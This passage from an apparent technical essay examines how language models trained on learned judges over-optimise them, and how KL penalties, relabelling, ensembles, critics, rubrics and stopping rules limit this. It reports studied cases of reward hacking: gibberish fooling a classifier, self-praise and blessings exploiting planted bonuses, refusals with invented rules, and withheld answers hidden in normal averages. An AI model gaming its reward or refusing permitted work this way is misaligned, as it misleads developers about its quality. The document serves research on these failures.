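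Before this training, 63% of the network's notes were in stretches that repeated one note excessively. Afterwards almost none were, and listeners preferred the new melodies. The researchers also trained a version on the rules alone, without the penalty. The pretrained network assigned that version's notes a typical probability of 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options. By that measure, this version had lost what it had learned from real songs.

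Staying close to the pretrained network also had drawbacks. Of the three penalised versions, the one that stayed closest still wrote runs of repeated notes, probably because the pretrained network tended to produce them. Listeners liked its melodies less than those of the other two.

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* did produce exploits. The network wrote chemical formulas as strings of letters and earned rewards for molecules that were valid, easy to make and similar to drugs. It could score well by writing the one-letter molecule "N" again and again, or a long chain of carbon atoms, until the researchers added rules against both. Even then it favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score for similarity to drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to how common carbon was in the pretrained network's output. The penalty for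 these molecules was therefore small, as it was for the fluent exploit in the worked example.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty when training a pretrained language model on a learned reward model. Their student, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, wrote 24-token continuations of passages from books. In one task, people picked the happiest of four continuations, and in another the most vividly descriptive. After about 5,000 such choices per task, people preferred the trained student's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

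The labellers in these tasks judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A developer whose base model already writes coherently can use the same approach instead of rewarding coherence. Keeping the student close to the base model preserves much of that coherence without giving the student a coherence judge to exploit.

The same β led to quite different divergences in different runs, so the researchers often adjusted it automatically. They chose a target divergence, 10 nats for happiness and 6 for description, and after each batch applied

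error = (current divergence − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 10 nats and the student has moved 15, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. β keeps rising until the student moves back towards the target.

They also rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. Without a fixed scale, β means very little, because doubling every score has the same effect on the solution as halving β. For news summaries they set β to 0.1, so one extra standard deviation of score offset the penalty for moving 10 nats from the original model.

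In one test, the judge was an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews, and a student trained without the penalty for moving away from the base model learned to write gibberish. Whatever the passage was about, the student continued it with text like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". On average, the classifier gave these continuations a 99.97% probability of being positive.

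A programming error created an accidental test of the opposite case by reversing the reward but leaving the pull towards natural language in place. The instructions had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the student learned to write explicit text in response to any prompt, however innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. They describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad", as one would expect when the penalty preserves fluency and the reward is reversed.

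### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to get posterior probabilities. Here the base model is the prior, exp(*r*(*y*)/β) is the evidence from the judge, and the ideal student is the posterior.

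Writing π\* for that posterior, one can rearrange the objective as

*J* = β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Since *Z* doesn't depend on the student, maximising *J* is the same as bringing the student as close as possible to π\*. The penalty therefore changes the target of training from the single highest-scoring output to a whole distribution of outputs.

That difference matters even with a perfect judge. If one story were the most coherent, a student fully optimised without a penalty would write it every time, but a storyteller should produce varied stories. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and treat it as a separate problem from flawed rewards. The penalty addresses both problems, which is one reason experiments that use it are hard to interpret.

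The Bayesian reading also clarifies what a small β implies. If a reward model learned from a teacher's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2 points means that the teacher would prefer the higher-scoring text with odds of e², or about 7 to 1. At β = 1, the solution multiplies the base model's odds of producing that text over the other by the same factor. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e²⁰, or about 485 million, as though ten independent judges had each preferred that text at 7 to 1. This is more trust than any coherence judge deserves, especially on strange text.

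Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives developers little help in choosing β. It also takes the reward as given, so if the judge is wrong, even a correct update moves the student toward the judge's errors.

### Why the precaution needs a base model

With jco's original student, the prior contains no information about language. If the starting policy gives each of *V* tokens the same probability, every string of *n* tokens has probability 1/*Vⁿ*. The base probabilities then cancel out, and the solution becomes

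π(*y*) ∝ exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

among strings of the same length. Only the score matters. If there were as many gibberish strings scoring 10 as coherent ones scoring 8, the gibberish would get 88% of their combined probability at β = 1. If jco was right that routes to fooling the teacher far outnumber routes to real language, it would get more.

A penalty on distance from a uniform policy does have one effect. For strings of *n* tokens, the divergence is

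KL(π ‖ uniform) = *n* ln *V* − *H*(π),

where *H*(π) is the entropy of the student's output, the average of −ln π(*y*), which measures how varied the output is. The penalty therefore works as a bonus for variety. It would discourage the student from repeating one string for ever, but a varied collection of gibberish would satisfy it just as well as a varied collection of stories.

Ziegler and colleagues tested this in their experiment with the review classifier, where they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus aimed at 30 nats, about as much variety as 10¹³ equally likely continuations. The student still wrote gibberish, in slightly more varied combinations, and scored as well as the student with no bonus. Their student also had the advantage of pretraining, which jco's would lack.

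### How well the penalty works in practice

There is much stronger evidence that a penalty prevents gibberish than that it prevents exploitation in general. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty let the student reach a higher score from its judge at any given divergence from the base model, but made no measurable difference to the gold judge's score at that divergence. The penalty mainly determined how far the student moved along the same curve of gold score against divergence.

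*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an essay on the safety of models trained to predict, concludes that explicitly penalising divergence from the base model has much the same effect as stopping training once the student reaches a chosen divergence. It adds that PPO already limits the size of each step, so a student trained without a penalty is still restrained somewhat. On this view, the OpenAI summariser that wrote about stubbornness whatever the post's subject went wrong because it moved 250 nats from its starting model, and any method of keeping it closer would have helped.

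Liu and colleagues report a more discouraging result. Their Llama student exploited its judge at every penalty weight they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and the gold judge's scores fell much as they did with no penalty.

Even the strongest of these penalties may have been too weak. GRPO rescales the scores in each group to a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, the formula then favours a response by a factor of roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, for each standard deviation it scores above the average. That is more than enough to make an occasional exploit common. The rescaling also magnifies small differences once most responses score alike, while the penalty stays the same. A weight of 1 might have prevented the exploitation, but it might also have prevented most of the learning. Yue and Vance's judges also passed on their blind spots under a penalty of 0.2.

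A tight limit may even push the student towards the crudest exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that students relied more on simple features such as length when they were small or had a small KL budget. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. These students learned directly from preference labels, without a separate judge, but the worked example suggests why students trained with one might behave similarly. Longer sentences or a few more connecting words add very little divergence, while a better plot may require many unlikely choices.

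Aouad and colleagues tested the formula without training a student. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and weighted each response by the exponential of its score. As the judge was trained on more labels, the best results improved along almost the same flattening curve as best-of-*n*. So a perfect optimiser of the penalised objective is still limited by what its judge has learned. The test is less informative about rare exploits, because a response that the base model writes once in a billion times would almost certainly be missing from the sample.

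#### A quality the judge can't assess

The most encouraging evidence comes from Samuel and colleagues, who wanted a chat model that wrote like a native Norwegian speaker but had hardly any suitable training data. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model pretrained on Norwegian text, used 1,000 English examples to teach it the format of a conversation, and then trained it on its own Norwegian responses. The judge was Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that understands Norwegian but writes it badly. It assessed the general quality of the responses, and its instructions didn't target fluency. The KL weight was 0.01.

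Five native speakers then compared responses for fluency alone. With ties counted as half a win, the student won 91.8% of comparisons against its own judge and 67.5% against a version of the same base model trained on machine-translated responses. The translated responses contained phrases that no Norwegian would use, and that second model had learned to imitate them.

The researchers repeated the training with seven other judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The judges' fluency ranged from 39% to 84%, but every student scored between 92% and 94%. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its student's was 0.07. In a longer run, fluency stayed at about 93% after the first 50 steps.

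This helps preserve a quality that the base model has and the judge doesn't measure. Samuel and colleagues think their student's Norwegian stayed fluent mainly because the student trained only on text it had written itself, so nothing pushed it towards clumsy phrasing. Their experiments varied the judge, the length of training and the starting data but not the KL penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

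The result is less reassuring when the judge scores coherence, because its mistakes reward some incoherent text, whereas a judge that ignores fluency gives the student no reason to change it. The Norwegian student's starting point also mattered, because staying close to a model preserves its faults too. When the researchers translated the 1,000 English examples before using them, the final student's fluency was 91.0% instead of 94.2%.

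### Where the penalty fails in theory

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors have a heavy tail. Consider again a judge whose error exceeds any large number *x* with probability 1/*x*². It overrates one text in a trillion by more than a million points. Suppose the student writes such texts one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. Its divergence is

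0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The average score has risen by at least 1,000 points and the penalty at β = 1 is 0.02 points, but the quality of the text is essentially unchanged. With even rarer texts, the score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The formula for the best student also fails, since *Z* is infinite for every β.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors have a light tail, relaxing the penalty lets the best student reach any level of quality, the opposite of the result for heavy tails. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tail result is mainly a warning about future reward models.

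A base model's probabilities are also a poor guide to which outputs are acceptable. The model learned to predict human writing, which includes plenty of bad stories, evasive answers and spam, so it gives all of these a reasonable probability. If it begins a refusal 1% of the time and the student always refuses, using the wording the base model would, the student's KL divergence from the base model is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is less than half a point, however long the refusals are.

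A strange text also adds less to the penalty once the base model can predict how it continues. Suppose the base model gives the word "easily" a probability of 0.001 the first time, 0.05 the second, 0.5 the third and 0.95 every time after that. A student that always writes the word 100 times is about 16 nats from the base model, and two-thirds of that comes from the first three words. If it always wrote a fixed string of 100 tokens that were as unlikely as random ones under the base model, it would be 1,082 nats away. This may be part of why Gwern's folk tunes could still collapse into one endlessly repeated note under a strong penalty.

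### Other measures of distance

The weakness in both arguments is the logarithm. Making an output a billion times more probable adds only 20.7 to its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*)²/π₀(*y*) − 1,

uses the ratio of the probabilities directly. Replacing the KL divergence with it in the objective and repeating the earlier argument gives a different solution,

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *c*)/(2β),

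for outputs that score above a threshold *c*, and zero for all others. The threshold is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The student's probabilities now grow in proportion to the score above the threshold instead of exponentially.

For the worked example at β = 0.1, the results are very different:

| Exploit | Base model's probability | With KL penalty | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
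| Gibberish | 0.0000001% | 62% | 0.000001% |
| Fluent | 1% | almost 100% | 13% |

A given β doesn't make the two penalties equally strict, but no choice of β removes the main difference between them. In the gibberish example, the KL solution multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the good story by 485 million, while the chi-squared solution multiplies them by 4. The chi-squared penalty also works in the heavy-tailed example, where the student gained 1,000 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, because that student's chi-squared divergence would be about a million.

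The fluent exploit still gets 13% because it is common under the base model, whichever measure of distance is used. Chi-squared penalties are also harder to estimate. The ratio of two models' probabilities for a long text can be extremely large, so a few samples may dominate the estimate.

Another option is to penalise differences in occupancy, meaning how often each model reaches a given situation, instead of differences in the choices the student and the base model make there. This matters most for a system that acts on its surroundings, because one slightly more probable action can lead to a completely new situation. For a student that only writes, the situation is the text so far. The token-by-token penalties already add up to the divergence between whole texts, so measuring occupancy would add little.

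### Why many recent recipes leave it out

Many developers now train models without a KL penalty. Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models up to K3 as examples in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, their recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version.

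The most important reason is that these recipes rely heavily on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether an answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Lambert says that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A student that keeps moving away from its base model while solving more problems may just be learning. This argument doesn't apply to coherence, because no program can check it in this way.

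When the reward comes from a learned judge, faster improvement is a weaker reason to omit the penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty makes the score rise more slowly, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that some of the increase it prevents would not have reflected better quality.

Lambert also describes a newer problem in large training systems, which often generate text with one copy of the student while updating another. In long tasks with many steps, the two copies can drift apart. Developers now limit this drift instead of the student's distance from the base model, for example by ignoring tokens to which the two copies give very different probabilities. This keeps individual updates stable but doesn't limit the total distance from the base model, so the student could still reach an exploit over many stable updates.

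Reinforcement learning may also stay fairly close to the base model without an explicit constraint. Research that Lambert cites found that, among the policies that solve a new task, training on the student's own outputs tends to reach one with low divergence from the original model. This is useful when the reward is reliable, but the nearest policy that scores well with a coherence judge may be one that adds "therefore" to every paragraph.

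Liu and colleagues had the best reason for omitting the penalty with a learned judge, because they had tried it and seen no benefit. Their test covered one student, one judge and fairly small penalty weights, so it gives more reason to doubt the penalty than to train without any limit. Omitting the penalty saves the memory and computation that the frozen base model needs, but the developer then has to find another way to stop the student before its score no longer reflects the quality of its writing.

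## Improving the judge and stopping in time

A KL penalty restrains the student but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Developers can also improve the judge, or stop training before the student exploits those mistakes too heavily. Researchers have mostly tested these precautions with judges of general quality or factual accuracy, though one project rewarded coherence directly.

### Relabelling the student's new text

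Relabelling keeps a reward model from going stale as the student's writing changes. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the student on the reward model's scores until quality stops rising with them.
2. Have the teacher judge a sample of the student's latest texts.
3. Train the reward model on those judgements.
4. Resume training the student with the updated reward model.

If the student has started putting "therefore" in every sentence, the teacher can mark the new sample down, and the reward model can learn from that judgement.

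*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks. In one, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the teacher. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the teacher. The teacher wrote a detailed critique of each text and then scored it from 0 to 100. For stories, it judged overall quality, but its instructions said a great story must have logical coherence. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model and was therefore much weaker than the teacher.

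They first trained each student directly on the teacher's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the teacher's score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then calculated how much of that gain each cheaper method recovered:

share recovered = (method's score − untrained score) / (directly trained score − untrained score).

A method that raised the story score by 31 points would have recovered 31/39, or about 80%.

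| Student | Judge | Share recovered | Teacher judgements, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, stories | Never updated | 8% | – |
| Qwen3 8B, stories | New grading instructions | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3 8B, stories | Retrained on small batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3 8B, stories | Retrained on large batches | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | Never updated | 39% | – |
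| Haiku 4.5, plans | New grading instructions | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5, plans | Retrained | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Giving the judge new instructions was the update that took the fewest resources, but it helped the story writer mainly the first time and didn't help the planner at all. Retraining the judge worked much better. In the smallest version of retraining for stories, the judge started with 3,000 of the teacher's judgements and got 1,500 more after every 500 training steps.

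The written critiques were essential. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model on the teacher's scores alone, using as much data as in the largest version, the student began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. This makes sense, since a score carries little information. But a judge that copies the teacher's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, as probably happened with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges.

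The most convincing evidence for relabelling comes from a follow-up test that started again from the untrained student and trained it with judges from different rounds. Training with the second- and third-round judges recovered the whole gap, but training with the first-round judge, which had learned only from the untrained student's stories, didn't. All the judges agreed with the teacher about equally well at the start, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps. So relabelling removed errors that a test on the untrained student's writing would have missed.

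Relabelling still can't remove the teacher's own errors. The teacher also measured success in this experiment, so a story that fooled it would have counted as progress. Even direct training on the teacher's scores eventually made the students' output collapse into a narrow range, and the researchers had to choose a cut-off by hand. They ran each method only once or twice. Relabelling also doesn't always work. Gwern's folk tunes kept collapsing through about 23 rounds of new ratings.

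It is unclear which texts the teacher should relabel. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation to rewards that don't distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, which suggests relabelling mainly the highest-scoring texts. But when Ye and Benton picked examples for new grading instructions, those on which the judge and teacher disagreed most worked no better than random ones.

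A student that starts from random weights would need relabelling most, because its writing changes so much during training. Nobody has measured how many labels that would take.

### Several judges instead of one

An older precaution is to use an ensemble of reward models trained separately on the same labels. Their scores tend to be similar for ordinary text and to differ for strange text, because the labels don't determine how a model should score text very different from the examples. If three models give a text 9, 8 and 2, the developer can use the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a penalty for the spread. Either way, the student gains little from a text that only two of the three score too highly.

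*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tested both rules and found that they helped. However, every extra model has to score everything the student writes. WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single model. That model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals, but the developer still has to train them all.

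Ensembles reduced exploitation without eliminating it, as Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reported in *Helping or Herding?*, because the models often made the same mistakes. Averaging can't correct a mistake that every judge makes. For *n* judges,

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / *n*.

In the earlier best-of-100 example, where quality and error vary equally, a perfect judge would pick a text with an average quality of 2.51. Adding judges brings the result closer to that:

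| Number of judges | Quality if all errors are independent | Quality if half the error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.05 |

Averaging the scores of a hundred judges that share half their error variance is less accurate than averaging those of five judges with independent errors. Taking the lowest score has the same weakness, because when all the judges overrate a text, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

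Newer work suggests that language-model judges share many of their errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a much stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. The weak judge wrongly marked about seven times as many requirements as met, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only one half of a two-part requirement.

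Giving one model different prompts doesn't produce independent judges. Ye and Benton averaged scores from their three best sets of grading instructions, with several gradings of each story, and the student still over-optimised. Yue and Vance had five different models vote, but this failed because the models rejected the same answers. An ensemble is therefore worth using when its members make different mistakes, and adding judges that make the same ones helps little.

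### Training a critic against the student

A developer can search for the judge's errors before the student finds them. In adversarial training of a reward model, an attacking model learns to write bad text that gets high scores. The developer adds this text to the training data as the loser in new comparisons, retrains the reward model and repeats the attack. Bukharin and colleagues used their attacking student in this way.

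Each round requires another reinforcement learning run and fixes only the errors that the attacker finds. The developer also needs another way to identify bad text, since the reward model rates it highly. Gibberish is easy to spot, but catching a fluent story that contradicts itself requires the same coherence judgement that the reward model was trained to make.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, reduce the problem by asking a narrower question. A text is free of errors if it passes every possible check, so

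correctness = minimum, over all checks, of (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail).

Running every check takes a lot of resources, so a second language model, the critic, learns to pick one that the text will probably fail. In the main experiment, students wrote eight-sentence biographies. The critic picked a claim that was likely to be false, and an automatic fact-checker compared it with Wikipedia. The critic earned 1 if the claim was false, the student earned 1 if it was true, and the other model earned 0. Both models kept training, so the critic adapted as the student's mistakes changed.

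The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student were:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Factual accuracy score | Fact-checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and fact-checker | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

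The critic's student was slightly more accurate than the student whose facts were all subject to checking, and it required less than a fifth as much checking.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter student with the critic's weights frozen. The student's accuracy score was 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a critic that kept learning. But it achieved this by writing less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training. The student whose critic kept learning gave 21.6. In a similar experiment on code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the student learned to avoid the bugs the critic looked for.

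The checker matters even more. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 0.607, slightly below where it had started.

For coherence, a critic could claim that two passages contradict each other, and a checker would only have to compare those two. That should be easier than scoring a whole story, particularly as de Langis and colleagues' models struggled with contradictions between distant passages. But an invented plot can't be checked against Wikipedia, so the checker would have to be another language model, and the student could learn to write contradictions that it misses. Wu and colleagues expect their method to work for stories but haven't tested it.

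#### Text GANs

jco, thinking further about the original proposal, brought up an older adversarial method, the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network generates samples while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator earns its reward by fooling the discriminator, and both keep training. Applied to text, this has an obvious attraction. The discriminator needs no teacher, because it already knows which texts came from people, and any exploit soon becomes an example of fake text.

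GANs produced impressive images but never did well with text, partly because text is made of separate tokens. An image generator can learn from the discriminator how a small change to each pixel would make the picture more convincing. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so a text generator usually has to learn from a score through reinforcement learning, which is noisy. A generator can also settle on a few safe sentences that pass as real.

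The commenter who had criticised jco's proposal thought nobody was sure why text GANs failed, but suspected that reinforcement learning was too inefficient for the very small networks of the time. If so, larger networks might do better. The commenter also suspected that next-token prediction is a more efficient way to learn language, in which case GANs could still help refine a model after pretraining. RLAC is similar in that its student and critic both start as pretrained models, but its critic gets its verdicts from a source of facts instead of a comparison with human text.

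Even a successful text GAN would reward text that its discriminator classifies as human-written, rather than text that is coherent, and people write plenty of incoherent text.

### Changing what the judge looks for

The easiest change to a prompted judge is to tell it which exploits to penalise. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, did this with a coherence reward. Their student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewrote Wikipedia passages in easier words for language learners. It earned separate rewards for easy vocabulary, preserved meaning and coherence.

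A larger Qwen3 model read the original and the rewritten passage and scored the rewrite's coherence from 0 to 100. Its instructions told it to penalise repetitive template phrasing and unnatural sentence patterns heavily. With *c* as that score divided by 100, the reward was

max[1 − ((1 − *c*)/0.4)², 0] − 0.05 *J*.

The last term discourages copying. *J* is the number of too-difficult words that appear in both passages, divided by the number that appear in either. If the original has ten such words and the rewrite keeps five and adds none, *J* is 0.5 and the deduction is 0.025.

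Because of the squared term, each extra point adds less reward as the score rises. Going from 60 to 70 raises the reward by 0.44, but going from 90 to 100 raises it by only 0.06. Training therefore pushes the student strongly away from bad writing but only weakly toward the very highest scores, where a judge's errors tend to be concentrated. The researchers report that a linear version produced less natural text.

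Two other language models scored the results. Average coherence was 88.7 before training, 83.1 after training with all three rewards, and 54.6 after training without the coherence reward. So the coherence reward prevented most of the damage from the vocabulary reward, but the student still became less coherent. Because the comparison removes the whole coherence reward, it doesn't show whether the penalties for templates and copying made any difference. Jeong and colleagues also relied largely on automated scoring, and one of the two scoring models came from the same family as the judge.

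#### Finding the features a judge overrates

Penalties like these require the developer to guess which exploits the student will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving judges known faults. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. The tasks were following instructions and answering medical questions.

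The student exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers. Blessings were about as common in successful medical answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the student began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the student took more than 450 steps to begin exploiting it on either task. This may be because training reinforces everything in a good answer, including the feature if it is present.

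This is a problem for coherence because the surface features that are easiest to exploit do accompany good writing. A student that learns to write better will probably use more connecting words, so a judge that overrates those words will have many to reward.

#### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of criteria. The judge decides whether the text meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers can read and correct the criteria, but the student can exploit a mistaken verdict on a single criterion or a gap in the list.

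Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems in students that answered medical and science questions. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous check and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge therefore removed much of the first problem, but it cost far more to run.

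Using a stronger judge did much less about gaps in the rubric. When the three stronger models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred those of the student trained with the strong judge to the untrained student's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained student's answers on 78.4%. The trained student's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding a fault.

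A coherence rubric would need the opposite balance, since Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters reported only faults. Criteria such as "has a clear opening" are easy to write and easy to satisfy with a formula.

One remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They removed the same criteria for every response to a given prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. A student can raise its score on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary if "well-organized" is always a criterion, but this works less reliably if the criterion is there only half the time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

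On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 57.4% late in training when half the rubric's criteria were removed, compared with 50.4% with the full rubric. The gain on medical questions was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%. The best scores during training were much closer between the two setups, so removing criteria mainly slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

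Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the method removes all three only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a group raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects. A developer can also repair a faulty rubric before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).

### Deciding when to stop

None of these measures keeps a judge reliable indefinitely, so developers also need a rule for when to stop training, and they can't base it on the training judge's score. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. A developer who waited for the training judge's score to level off would have ended up with a worse student than the one at step 240.

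#### A held-out judge

The most direct check is to have a stronger judge score a sample of the student's outputs at regular intervals, without using those scores in the reward. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps. Their stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for scoring every output.

When Ye and Benton updated their judge's instructions, they had the teacher score 100 texts every 50 steps. Their story writer produced 3,200 training stories over those 50 steps, so the sample was equivalent to about 3% of its output. They stopped training only if the teacher's score had dropped by at least one standard deviation. Such a large threshold avoids stopping because of noise, but it lets a slow decline continue for a while. They found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so it makes sense to save copies of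 the student and return to the best one.

A held-out judge misses any error that it shares with the training judge, which is why the teacher never caught Liu and colleagues' refusing student. A public benchmark can fail in the same way. One student that Wang and colleagues trained to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while a student trained without the bonus scored 8.5. On a stricter instruction-following test, the self-praising student did worse, scoring 23.7 to the other's 33.3.

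Agreement between the judge and the teacher on the student's current texts is an unreliable early warning. Ye and Benton sometimes found that the judge's and teacher's scores were positively correlated while the teacher's score was already falling. They also tried to predict each change in the teacher's score from the update to the student's weights, but overwhelmingly predicted increases, even during declines. They suspect that problems such as incoherence and excessive length cause sudden drops that a calculation based on small changes can't capture.

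#### Reading samples

People can notice problems that no automatic judge has been told to look for, such as the invented rules in those refusals. But reading is slow, and small samples miss rare exploits. If an exploit appears in 10% of outputs, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include it. If it appears in 1%, the sample will miss it about 60% of the time. Also reading the highest-scoring outputs improves the odds of finding exploits, which tend to score highly.

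Readers should also compare recent outputs with early ones. Fifty stories that end by praising their own structure, when none did at the start, are a clear sign of an exploit, whereas a single one could be an odd choice by the writer. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with a language-model agent that searched training logs for such changes. It detected the exploit in all six runs and estimated its starting point to within 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Neither people nor agents are likely to spot a well-hidden contradiction this way, because a story that contains one looks much like a consistent story.

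#### Divergence and the student's own probabilities

Tracking the KL divergence from the base model takes almost no compute and needs no judge. If an earlier run with a similar student and judge got worse after 10 nats, a developer can stop the next one before that point. Without such a run, the divergence is hard to interpret. In the biography experiment, it rose both for the critic's student, which was becoming more accurate, and for the fixed reward model's student, which showed no matching gain in accuracy. Divergence also gives little warning of exploits that are already fairly probable under the base model.

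Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different measure that uses only the student's probabilities. They put the rubric in the student's prompt and sample ten answers, then calculate how probable the student finds each of those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ln(probability without the rubric) − ln(probability with it)].

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the student learns to answer as though it always had the rubric. In four training runs, the gap closely followed the stronger models' rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving in the middle of training, while the judges' scores kept rising.

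A developer could try the same calculation with a description of coherent writing in place of the rubric, but the calculation can't detect a fault in the description. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though the same three models preferred the untrained student when they compared answers without the rubric.

#### Results by category

An average score can rise while performance on an important part of the task gets worse. Over the medical run with the strong judge, the student met more of the criteria that called for including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those that called for avoiding a fault (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The fault criteria carried so little weight that this decline didn't show in the total. Similarly, Yue and Vance's students withheld answers they knew about former states while their overall refusal rate looked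 normal.

For coherence, a developer could separately track links between neighbouring sentences, contradictions and irrelevant material, and split the results by story length and genre. A student that improves on links but gets worse on contradictions in long stories is probably exploiting the judge, whatever its average score. Finer categories need more judgements, because splitting 100 stories ten ways leaves only ten in each group, too few to tell a real decline from chance. The breakdown also covers only the categories someone thought to define, so a student that began ending every story with a dream might still do well in all of them.
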